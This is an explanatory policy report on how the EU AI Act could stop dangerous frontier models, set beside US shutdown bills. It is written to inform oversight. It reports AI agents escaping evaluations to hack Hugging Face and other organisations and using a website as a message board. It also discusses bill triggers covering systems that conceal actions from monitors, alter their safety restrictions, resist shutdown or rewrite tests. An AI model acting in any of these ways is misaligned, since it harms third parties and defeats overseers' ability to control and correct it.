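A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff when its powers took effect, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the unit that evaluates models at 36 people, which may be the safety team counted on a slightly different date.

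Critics think too few people work on enforcement. Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI counted only about 35 and told Soares that they should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Christoph adds that few independent evaluators are qualified to test frontier models, and that the Omnibus has given the AI Office more to supervise.

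The European Commission replies in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* that the AI Office has set up the "structures and competencies" it needs, and will use its formal powers where informal dialogue is not enough. The Commission has also proposed 38 more posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. If all of them went to the compliance and safety teams, those teams would grow from 72 people to 110, still well short of 160.

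The implementing regulation also lets the AI Office appoint members of the scientific panel as evaluators without a separate selection procedure. CCIA Europe objected that the same panel raises the alerts, so its members might be testing their own suspicions. That concern is reasonable for a particular evaluation, and the Commission could address it by choosing members who had no part in the alert.

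The shortage matters most when a provider disputes the risk. If a provider admits that its model is out of control, a few officials can draft a withdrawal request in an afternoon. If it insists that the risk is acceptable and sends 2,000 pages of test results as proof, the AI Office needs people who can find the mistake. With the 5 to 15 providers that the Code's drafters expected, the safety team has about three to eight members for each, assuming they do no other work. A developer with hundreds of researchers will usually know far more about its model than the team does.

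## What a withdrawal may not reach: downloaded copies and models inside the company

If the AI Office finds the mistake in those 2,000 pages and the Commission requests that the provider withdraw and recall the model, how much use of the model stops depends on where the copies are and who runs them.

A withdrawal concerns supply on the EU market, so a developer that closes its European customers' accounts has complied, even if it keeps selling the same model in Japan and the United States. Its servers in Ireland could presumably keep answering requests from Brazil, since the definition depends on where the developer supplies the model, not where its servers are. In July, AP described the sanction as cutting off a company's access to the EU market. By contrast, a shutdown would halt every copy under the developer's control, whoever was using it.

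Withdrawing a model from the EU market protects Europeans from bad advice or unfair decisions by products sold in Europe, but it does little against criminals who use the model to attack German hospitals from a country where it is still on sale. A withdrawal can also cut off more users than an authority asked for. In June, Anthropic cut off everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality. A customer's country is easier to check than their nationality, so an EU withdrawal would probably affect only customers in the EU.

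| Where the model is | What a withdrawal and recall would stop | What keeps running | Who could stop the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the developer's servers | Access for EU customers | Service to other countries and the developer's own use | The developer |
| In another company's product that calls the developer's servers | The model's answers to that product in the EU | The rest of the product, including actions it has already queued | The product's provider or deployer |
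| In another company's product that has its own copy | The supply of new copies | The existing copy, until that company removes it | That company or the firm that hosts its servers |
| Published for anyone to download | Downloads from the developer's own page | Every downloaded copy and every version made from one | Whoever runs each copy |
| Offered only outside the EU | Nothing | Everything | The developer or another country's government |
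| Used only inside the developer | Probably nothing, and at most use by staff in the EU | Use by staff elsewhere | The developer |

### Copies in other people's hands

The Commission addresses its request to the model's provider. If a software company runs its own copy of the model in a transcription product for hospitals, the provider can tell the company to delete the copy, but whether the company must do so depends on their contract. A national authority could order the product off the market under Article 79 if the product is risky and breaks the Act, but it would have to show this for each product separately.

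Models with open weights are harder still to withdraw. One form of recall is getting the product back, but this achieves little here because someone who returns a file still has a copy. The developer usually doesn't know who downloaded the weights and can't disable those copies remotely. It can delete its own download page, ask other sites to remove their copies and publish a warning. These steps reduce new downloads, but anyone who has already saved the model can keep using it.

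The European Commission says that a company that fine-tunes a model (trains it further for its own purposes) may become the provider of a new model. A request to the original developer would not bind that company, so the Commission might need to send it a separate request. People who run the model for private purposes are not deployers under the Act.

A developer that cannot carry out a recall request has a reasonable defence, because the request must be "necessary and appropriate" and a fine requires intent or negligence. A developer has arguably done everything an appropriate recall could require if it deleted its files and warned its users within a day, but not if it left the download page up for a month.

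For open models, the time to prevent harm is therefore before publication. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the Act's computing threshold or learning that it will. Because developers plan large training runs well in advance, they can often give notice before training ends. The Commission also expects its discussions with them to start early in development. The AI Office can then question a plan to publish the weights while the developer can still change it.

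### Models offered only outside the EU

If a developer never supplies a model in the EU, the Commission has nothing to withdraw. The Act's rules on models apply to a foreign company only if it places a model on the EU market. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) explains that another clause covers foreign companies when people use an AI system's output in the EU. That clause mentions systems but not models. It could therefore cover a New York recruitment firm that uses AI to rank applicants for a German client, but might not cover the developer of the underlying model.

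It is less clear whether a limited release places a model on the EU market. In spring 2026 Anthropic offered its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected technology partners and cybersecurity companies. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported in May that European authorities had very little insight into the model after four or five meetings with the company, while Britain's AI Security Institute had tested it directly. Supply doesn't have to be public or paid to count under the Act, so a single partner using the model in the EU would probably be enough to place it on the market. If no partner used it there, the Commission would depend on the developer's goodwill.

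### Models used only inside the company

Developers often use a model internally for months before selling it, and they never sell some models. Pistillo notes that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and cites METR's estimate that internal models in early 2026 were on average about two months ahead of public ones. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, expect internal models to be more capable than public ones most of the time, and warn that the internal models may run with fewer safeguards. Companies also use internal models to build their successors, so a fault in one could affect the next.

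The Act's duties for models start when a provider places a model on the market. This means first supplying it for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. In the ordinary sense of the word, a company that lets its own staff use its model has not supplied it to anybody.

Pistillo examines two ways of reaching internal models despite this. The first is to read "use on the Union market" broadly enough to cover use in the provider's own business. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models support this reading, because their examples of placing a model on the market include one "used for internal processes". But Pistillo doubts that the reading fits the natural meaning of the phrase. It would also remove most of the difference between placing on the market and putting into service, which the Act defines separately.

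The other way, which Pistillo finds more persuasive, relies on recital 97:

1. The developer connects its model to tools and company files, which makes it part of an AI system.
2. It gives that system to its staff in Paris. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use in the EU, so the developer has put the system into service.
3. Under recital 97, a provider that builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service has also placed the *model* on the market.
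4. If the model has systemic risk, Article 55 applies.

This argument covers most internal use that matters, because a model without tools can't do much. Its weak points are steps 2 and 3. Step 2 fails if a developer keeps the system away from its European offices, so whether the Act applies would depend on where employees sit, which has little to do with how dangerous the model is. Step 3 rests on a recital, which can't create a duty by itself.

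Recital 97 also contains an exception for models used in "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A model that only sorts the developer's old meeting notes might qualify. The European Commission interprets the exception as never covering a model with systemic risk. A frontier developer therefore can't rely on it, but for the Act to apply, the Commission would still have to show that the developer had placed the model on the market.

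Article 2(6) is a bigger obstacle. It exempts systems and models that a company develops and puts into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and development. Pistillo accepts that this could cover some internal models. A model that also drafts contracts for the legal department would not qualify, because research would not be its sole purpose. Safety researchers worry more about a model used only to design the next one, and that model might be exempt if commercial AI development counts as scientific research.

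Even if the Act does cover an internal model, withdrawing it would achieve little. Pistillo argues that using the model in the EU places it on the market, so a withdrawal might only end access for the staff in Paris while their colleagues in San Francisco kept using it. A request for mitigation measures would suit the problem better because it could cover how the developer contains the model, but the Commission would first have to evaluate the model.

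The Commission would also have to know that the model exists, and a model used only inside the company has no customers to complain about it. Reports from insiders may be more useful. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* describes a tool that lets engineers, contractors and other insiders report a provider to the AI Office anonymously and answer follow-up questions.

### Whether the Act covers a model still being tested

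Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development from the Act if they happen before a company places the model on the market or puts it into service. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before that point.

The lawyer Barry Scannell of William Fry considers this decisive. In Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), which Bot Mutiny summarises, Scannell said that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and that its drafters never envisaged agents escaping from a test. Scannell also thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company had put an escaped agent into service. Zhang Ying reaches a similar conclusion in Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), arguing that the Act's definitions together tie every duty in Chapter V to a release, because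 the legislators had in mind finished models rather than models that can do damage during training.

An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during a model's testing phase, but that the Act "becomes enforceable" if the model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison is a good argument for having such a law, but the Act's definitions don't depend on effects. A company places a model on the market by supplying it. If its agent breaks into another company's servers, it has not supplied the agent to that company in any commercial sense. The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that a test meets that description once the agents reach the internet, but the Act uses the term for planned trials of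 a system outside the laboratory.

The Commission has a better argument in Article 55(1)(b), which refers to risks from a model's *development*. That reference would have very little effect if Article 2(8) excluded everything before release. The Commission itself says that some duties cover the development phase of models "intended for, but prior to," placing on the market. This argument applies even if the model hasn't escaped or affected the EU market, but only if the developer intends to release it.

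The Code of Practice supports the same reading. Under its safety chapter, signatories should act throughout the model lifecycle, including development before a model reaches the market, and Measure 4.2 lets them continue developing a model only while they find its risks acceptable. The Model Report must describe how the company has used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. But Pistillo warns that whether early duties apply to a model the Act covers is a separate question from whether the Act covers a model that never leaves the company. Since a Model Report accompanies a release, a model that stays inside the company would not have one under the Code.

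Pistillo would treat testing before internal deployment, when staff start using a model, as exempt, and use after that as generally covered unless it is purely for research. Combined with the Commission's position, this gives four cases.

| Model under test | Does Article 55 cover the risks of the test? |
|---|---|
| Already on the EU market | Yes, because the exemption covers only activity before that point |
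| Not released, but already in everyday use by the developer's staff in the EU | Probably, if Pistillo's argument from recital 97 is right |
| Not in use yet, but intended for release in the EU | Disputed; the wording of Article 55(1)(b) favours the Commission |
| Not intended for release or everyday use | Probably not |

The last case leaves a gap that a developer could widen by never releasing its most dangerous model. Few developers would give up the revenue for that reason alone, but one that valued a model mainly for speeding up its own research might lose little by keeping it internal.

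### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the usual safeguards switched off, when its agents broke into Hugging Face and downloaded private code. Hugging Face stopped the attack without knowing its source and disclosed it on 16 July. On 21 July, OpenAI said that the agents were its own.

OpenAI has acknowledged that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that an internal team noticed in late May that models under test were reaching the internet. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, and Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

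A duty only to have a shutdown capability would therefore not have prevented the breach. In June the staff considered stopping the evaluation and chose not to. A duty to stop in defined conditions, such as any unauthorised contact with the internet, would have addressed that decision directly. Withdrawing the models from the EU market would not have helped, because the evaluation did not depend on having European customers. It could have continued as before even if the Commission had been able to have every OpenAI model taken off that market on 1 July.

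Which duty applied depends on the model. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more powerful unreleased model, which did most of the work. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market, the testing exemption did not protect OpenAI's use of it. Switching off the safeguards probably didn't change this, since the European Commission does not regard different stages of a model's development as different models. For the unreleased model, the answer depends largely on whether OpenAI planned to release it. Zhang writes that OpenAI did not, and if that is right, Article 55 probably doesn't cover the model.

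OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (2026), Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch take the view that the Act required this report but may not require one for future incidents. Constantin is less sure that the Act required even this one, because the reporting rules may not cover the unreleased model. OpenAI's decision to report doesn't show that it had to, since a company may report as a precaution. The Commission encourages this by not treating a report as an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

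### Anthropic's disclosure and the later OpenAI cases

*EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations. Anthropic halted all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, told the three organisations on 27 July and made the incidents public on 30 July. The halt prevented further incidents of this kind, but it probably came too late to interrupt any of these three, because Anthropic found them by reviewing past runs.

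The three models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased internal test model. Opus 4.7 was on sale by the time of the disclosure, so Article 55 clearly applied to it from its release. Whether Article 55 applied to the breach depends on whether the test happened before or after the release. The internal test model raises the same doubt as OpenAI's unreleased one.

Officials quoted in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* said both companies had told the Commission about their incidents before they became public. OpenAI was less forthcoming afterwards. In September, independent security researchers revealed that its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the claim that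 they had tried to exploit security flaws. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the case and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal incident report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that OpenAI had also not reported a case in which its agents had used a German-language website as a message board.

The Act requires reports only of "serious" incidents, and Euractiv suggests that OpenAI reads the word narrowly. That reading is defensible if the agents only fetched public files from RubyGems. If they tried to break in, it is less certain whether the incident counts as serious, because the Code's reporting deadlines depend mainly on the harm done, and a failed attempt may do none. Yet a failed attempt is a warning that could lead a developer to stop a test in time. The public learned of the agents' activity on RubyGems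 four months later, from outsiders. OpenAI announced on 1 October that it had warned over 100 organisations of possible access by its agents, as Faisal reports.

The Commission responded with information requests that ask, among other things, whether companies run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. It also warned developers in September to take incident reporting seriously, and on 9 October it convened a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models. Experts there raised concerns that many incidents go unreported, according to Euronews. By 6 December the Commission had not opened formal proceedings, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

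The Commission asked both companies whether the breaches affected organisations in the EU. The answer matters a great deal if the Commission relies on the effects of an escape, but much less if it relies on the duty to mitigate development risks. The Hugging Face breach affected customers in the EU, so the Commission could probably show an effect in that case. It may be harder to show one for the three organisations in Anthropic's case.

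Timing could also help the companies. The breaches happened before 2 August 2026, when the Act's fines for model providers began to apply. Article 55 already bound the companies, but EU law generally bars penalties that did not exist at the time of the conduct. The Commission would have a stronger case for fining failures that continued after that date, such as leaving a risk assessment uncorrected or a serious incident unreported.

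## What an express shutdown duty looks like: two American bills compared with EU law

Two American bills expressly require that frontier models can be shut down, whereas any such duty in EU law has to be inferred. California's legislature passed the first bill in August 2024, and the governor vetoed it a month later. The second has been before a committee of the US House of Representatives since July 2026. Neither bill is law, but they show what a legislature has to decide when it writes such a duty.

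### SB 1047: a shutdown capability before training

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, would have applied to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. This computing threshold is ten times the one at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The bill would also have covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million.

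Before starting to train such a model, its developer would have had to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown". A full shutdown meant halting the model's training, and also halting the model and all its derivatives as far as the developer controlled them. Derivatives included exact copies, lightly fine-tuned copies and copies combined with other software.

Suppose a developer is training a model on one group of machines while 1,000 copies of an earlier version serve customers and another 200 work for its own engineers. If the duty covers both models, the developer must be able to stop the training run and all 1,200 copies. An EU withdrawal would mainly affect the customers in Europe. Because the California duty began before training, there would have been no question whether it covered a model still in testing.

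SB 1047 also required each developer to write a safety protocol in advance that described in detail "the conditions under which a developer would enact a full shutdown". The developer chose the conditions, but had to implement the protocol as written, publish a redacted copy and show the full version to California's attorney general on request. A developer would have broken the law if it promised to shut down whenever a model under test reached the internet, but then let such a test continue.

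The bill also provided a second way to shut a model down if the developer failed to act. Companies that run large computing clusters had to be able to promptly shut down any machines a customer was using to train or operate models, if the customer was using enough computing power to train a covered model. The EU's rules for models have no equivalent, since they apply to the model's provider, not the company that rents out the machines.

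No state official could have ordered a shutdown directly, but the attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction. Fines would have applied only if a violation caused harm or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum was 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation and 30% for later ones, so a $200 million training run could have led to a fine of $20 million and then $60 million. A developer that lacked a shutdown capability, but had not caused such harm or danger, would have risked an injunction but not a fine.

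### Why the governor vetoed it

In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), Governor Gavin Newsom objected to how the bill selected models but did not mention its shutdown duty. He argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, and so imposed strict standards on even the basic functions of a large system. He agreed with the bill's author that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

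The first criticism also applies to the EU, which relies on a computing threshold, although the Commission can designate models below it. The second applies less, because the EU has separate rules for high-risk uses. It is also a weak argument against a shutdown duty in particular, because a developer about to train a model cannot know every setting in which people will use it, and the ability to stop the model is useful in all of them.

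### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, is a U.S. House bill that would direct the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to issue a rule imposing a shutdown duty within 90 days of the bill becoming law. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026.

The bill covers AI systems whose development took more than $100 million of computing power at US cloud prices. It applies to a company that operates such a system, or one that incorporates it, and offers it to others through an API or hosted service, if the company and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. DHS would have to update these definitions every year.

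The revenue test could leave new models uncovered at first. If it applies to each model separately, a model released in January 2028 would have no 2027 revenue and would be exempt until 2029, although its first year may be the riskiest. If it applies to all of a company's large models together, the duty would cover the biggest developers from the first day. DHS could settle this in its rule, and the second reading fits the bill's purpose much better.

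The definition could also include a software company that earns $600 million from a product built on someone else's model. That company can stop its product but not the model underneath. EU law deals with this through separate rules for systems and models, whereas the American bill leaves DHS to resolve it.

A covered company would have to maintain the technical ability to:

1. stop inference, which means running the trained model to produce outputs;
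2. end users' access;
3. suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that the company or DHS identifies as posing certain risks;
4. shut the system down.

Under the bill, DHS only has to consider requiring three milder measures: throttling (slowing a system down), disabling a single capability, and moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. The Office of Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) and the Turkish news agency Anadolu, however, both list throttling as required. These measures could matter most to a hospital that relies on the model, so leaving them optional is a weakness.

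H.R. 9917 also doesn't define "shut down". Under California's definition, training runs and internal copies have to stop too, but DHS would have to decide whether the same applies under H.R. 9917.

The bill also doesn't expressly require companies to test their shutdown capability. A technical defect doesn't count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. That is reasonable for a defect found in a drill, but a company that never holds drills might discover the defect during an emergency and could then argue that it still had 30 days to fix it.

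### When the government could order a shutdown

DHS would act through its cybersecurity agency, CISA, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. It could issue an emergency order once it determined that one of four kinds of incident had occurred:

- something sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system did something its developer or operator had not intended, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
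- the system concealed a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- the system pursued a goal that its developer or operator had not intended, for example by altering its safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission.

Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that supports the bill, describes it as letting the government act when a deployed system poses a "credible risk" of catastrophe. The bill's text is narrower because it requires an incident to have already happened. A test result would not be enough, even if it showed a credible risk.

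In another respect the triggers are very broad, since only the second requires harm. Read literally, the fourth would cover a coding agent that rewrites a test so its faulty program passes. DHS could hardly shut down a model for that, because its order must be proportionate to the incident. But the company would still have to report the incident within 15 days of learning of it.

The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating data, notify users as far as practicable and confirm that it had carried out the order. DHS would then check, if necessary by inspecting the company's premises. The company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, but the order would remain in force in the meantime. If DHS did not reply within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

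A company that broke the general rules could be fined up to $2 million a day, and one that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day. Thirty days of defiance could cost $600 million, about as much as the EU's maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. After that, the American fine would keep growing, while the Commission would need a new procedure to impose a second one. The EU's maximum is higher for the largest companies. Alphabet could owe €9 billion in Europe, and it would have to defy an American order for more than a year before its fines there reached that amount.

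### Where the bill stands

As of 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current term ends on 3 January. The *AI Kill Switch Act* page on the tracking site PRIA lists 12 cosponsors, two of them Republicans, and no recorded votes.

The bill's prospects may improve in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers and Lieu joins the party's House leadership. But if it has not passed by then, it will have to be reintroduced. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports that President Trump promised before the midterm elections to veto Democratic bills. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that Congress had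 no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final AI law.

### The bills beside the EU's rules

| | SB 1047 | AI Kill Switch Act | EU rules for models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations costing over $100 million, and of some fine-tuned models | Companies that earned at least $500 million from a system that took over $100 million of computing | Mainly providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
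| Capability required in advance | Full shutdown, before training begins | Stop inference, end access, suspend accounts, shut down | None stated; arguably implied if nothing else would adequately reduce a risk |
| Trigger for stopping | Conditions in the developer's own protocol | An incident that has occurred | Under the Code, risks the signatory finds unacceptable; for a Commission request, "necessary and appropriate" |
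| Who decides | The developer, or a court | DHS | The provider, or the Commission |
| Speed | "Promptly" | No fixed time; an appeal to DHS does not suspend the order | No fixed time; the Commission can make an urgent request the same day |
| Models used only inside the company | Covered | Unclear | Disputed |
| Downloaded copies | Not covered | Not expressly addressed | Out of reach in practice |
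| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30%, if there is harm or an imminent threat | $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an order | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

None of the three is strongest in every respect. SB 1047 defines what must stop and makes the developer commit to conditions for stopping it, but gives no official the power to order a shutdown. H.R. 9917 provides that power and requires companies to be able to carry out an order, but doesn't specify when a company must stop a model on its own initiative. EU law has versions of both the power to order a shutdown and the duty to stop, but lacks the American bills' express requirement that companies be able to shut a model down.

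### Who should hold the switch

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier and Klaassen (2026) object that the American proposals leave it dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what would be shut off and when this would be justified. The bills differ on these points. Under Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, companies would build a kill switch and decide when to use it, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Under the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*

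A company knows its model best and can shut it down within minutes, but it loses money by doing so. A government doesn't lose those sales, but it may act for political reasons or misunderstand the technology. The list of incidents, proportionality rule and court review in H.R. 9917 are meant to limit those risks.

Lieu argues that the government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models. The best evidence for this is the June 2026 order that led Anthropic to take two models offline worldwide. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the episode exposed enormous government power over frontier AI with no coherent standard for using it. Officials had to rely on export-control law, which Congress had not designed for this purpose. If the government can already force a shutdown under export-control law,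 a new law with triggers and appeals might restrain it, but only if officials used the new law instead, and H.R. 9917 does not require them to.

### What a shutdown would break, and what it would miss

Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that a shutdown could disrupt workflows overnight at businesses that have built a model into their daily work, and cause economic harm if someone triggered it too readily. The bills partly address this objection. SB 1047 required developers to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when carrying out a shutdown, and H.R. 9917 requires DHS to consider that risk when writing its rule, but neither requires a backup model.

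The opposite complaint is that a switch would not stop enough. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI runs on phones, laptops and networks everywhere, so "you'd have to find all of it" before shutting it down. That is true of AI in general, but the bills have a more limited aim, and a developer should at least be able to find the copies of a frontier model on its own servers.

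Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion piece by a group of lawyers and technologists, opens with a scenario in which a rogue AI has changed the passwords on its servers and locked out its controllers. They argue that a kill switch would not fix the problem and would create new dangers for critical infrastructure. They prefer rigorous testing, security by design and resilience. The scenario shows that a switch is useless if the model can disable it. SB 1047's duty on cluster operators partly addresses this, because whoever runs the machines can shut them down without the developer's passwords. Testing doesn't replace a way to stop a model, because even a well-tested model can go wrong.

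Bill Gates would require monitoring instead. In an interview that Giella quotes, he said that AI systems cannot yet take over computers on their own and resist being switched off. The Hugging Face incident supports the emphasis on monitoring, since OpenAI's staff received a warning and decided not to stop the test. But Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who supports the bill, reasonably points out that no law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful models, and a legislature that waits until they can't will have waited too long. Monitoring and shutdown also depend on each other, because a warning is of little use if nobody can act on it.

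In the Senate, Rand Paul blocked Kennedy's attempt to fast-track the AI Emergency Button Act on 16 September, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. H.R. 9917's high thresholds avoid most of that problem. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argues that a shutdown duty would help the industry, because developers that can control their agents will win customers. In his words, "brakes are the reason cars go fast". That may be right for a bank choosing a supplier, but if customers always paid enough for such control, there would be less need for a law.

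### Open weights

SB 1047 limited the shutdown duty to copies "controlled by a developer", so a company could publish a model's weights without breaching that duty. The bill might still have discouraged publication, because it banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. The ban also covered harm done by modified copies.

The wording of H.R. 9917 is less careful. A company that publishes weights but doesn't sell access to the model is probably not covered. But a company that publishes weights and also sells access would have to be able to "shut down such technology", with no exception for copies on other people's computers. Taken literally, this would stop large companies from publishing the weights of the models they sell. DHS could write an exception, since it has to consider how companies make their weights available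 when it updates the definitions. But a rule that covered only hosted models would let a developer avoid the duty by publishing its model's weights, which nobody can recall.

### The testing exclusion

Lieu's office says the bill addresses the problems behind the Hugging Face incident. That is doubtful, because a covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents escaped during an evaluation. Anadolu and Broadband Breakfast both noticed the mismatch. The text on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed that its agents were responsible, which may explain the mismatch.

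DHS could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment" and agents that are breaking into another company's servers have left any such environment. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define, and OpenAI could reply that its evaluation was still running. This dispute resembles the one in Europe over whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test.

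Some exclusion makes sense because developers test whether models will resist shutdown, and they would have an incentive to test less if every case of resistance counted as an incident. A better version would exclude only what happens inside the test environment. The law would then apply to an agent that reached a real company's servers during a test, but not to one that only tricked a simulated monitor.

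The exclusion applies to incident reports and emergency orders, not to the duty to have a shutdown capability, so that duty might extend to unreleased models. The bill defines a covered *system* only by computing cost. Offering a system to others is a condition for being a covered *company*, so a developer that qualifies because of one product could arguably need a shutdown capability for its internal models too. Broadband Breakfast, however, reads the bill as covering only systems that a company offers to others.

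### Proposals in Europe

Nobody appears to have formally proposed adding a shutdown duty for frontier models to EU law. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called for slower frontier AI development on 16 September. Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026) described the steps she announced against the danger of AI hacking as "partnerships and a meeting". She planned to invite the leading developers to discuss how the EU could support their own efforts to slow down, and to work with Canada, Britain and others on evaluating models. She described the existing AI Act as a crucial part of the guardrails.

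A short amendment could add a point to Article 55(1) requiring providers to be able to halt the training of a model with systemic risk and shut down every copy they control, and to test this ability regularly. The shutdown requirement would borrow from California's bill. Covering internal models would also require changing when the Act's duties begin, which would be far more contentious.

The closest European proposals are British and focus on data centres. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* describes an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill by the Labour MP Alex Sobel, which 11 MPs supported but the government had not endorsed. The amendment would let a minister shut down data centres or AI systems that posed a catastrophic risk. Operators would have to install the equipment needed for a shutdown and hold regular emergency exercises,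 which neither American bill expressly requires. They could challenge a shutdown in the High Court, and would have to take steps to prevent a repeat before resuming. In the House of Lords, Tim Clement-Jones proposed an amendment to the same bill whose powers would be used only as a last resort, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*.

Europeans also have reason to worry about other countries' power to shut models down. *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears* (Reiners, 2026) links the brief shut-off of American models to Europe's growing desire for its own AI. Under H.R. 9917, a DHS order to shut down a model could also cut off European hospitals and banks that use it. The company would have to notify them as far as practicable, but the bill gives European authorities no say in the decision.
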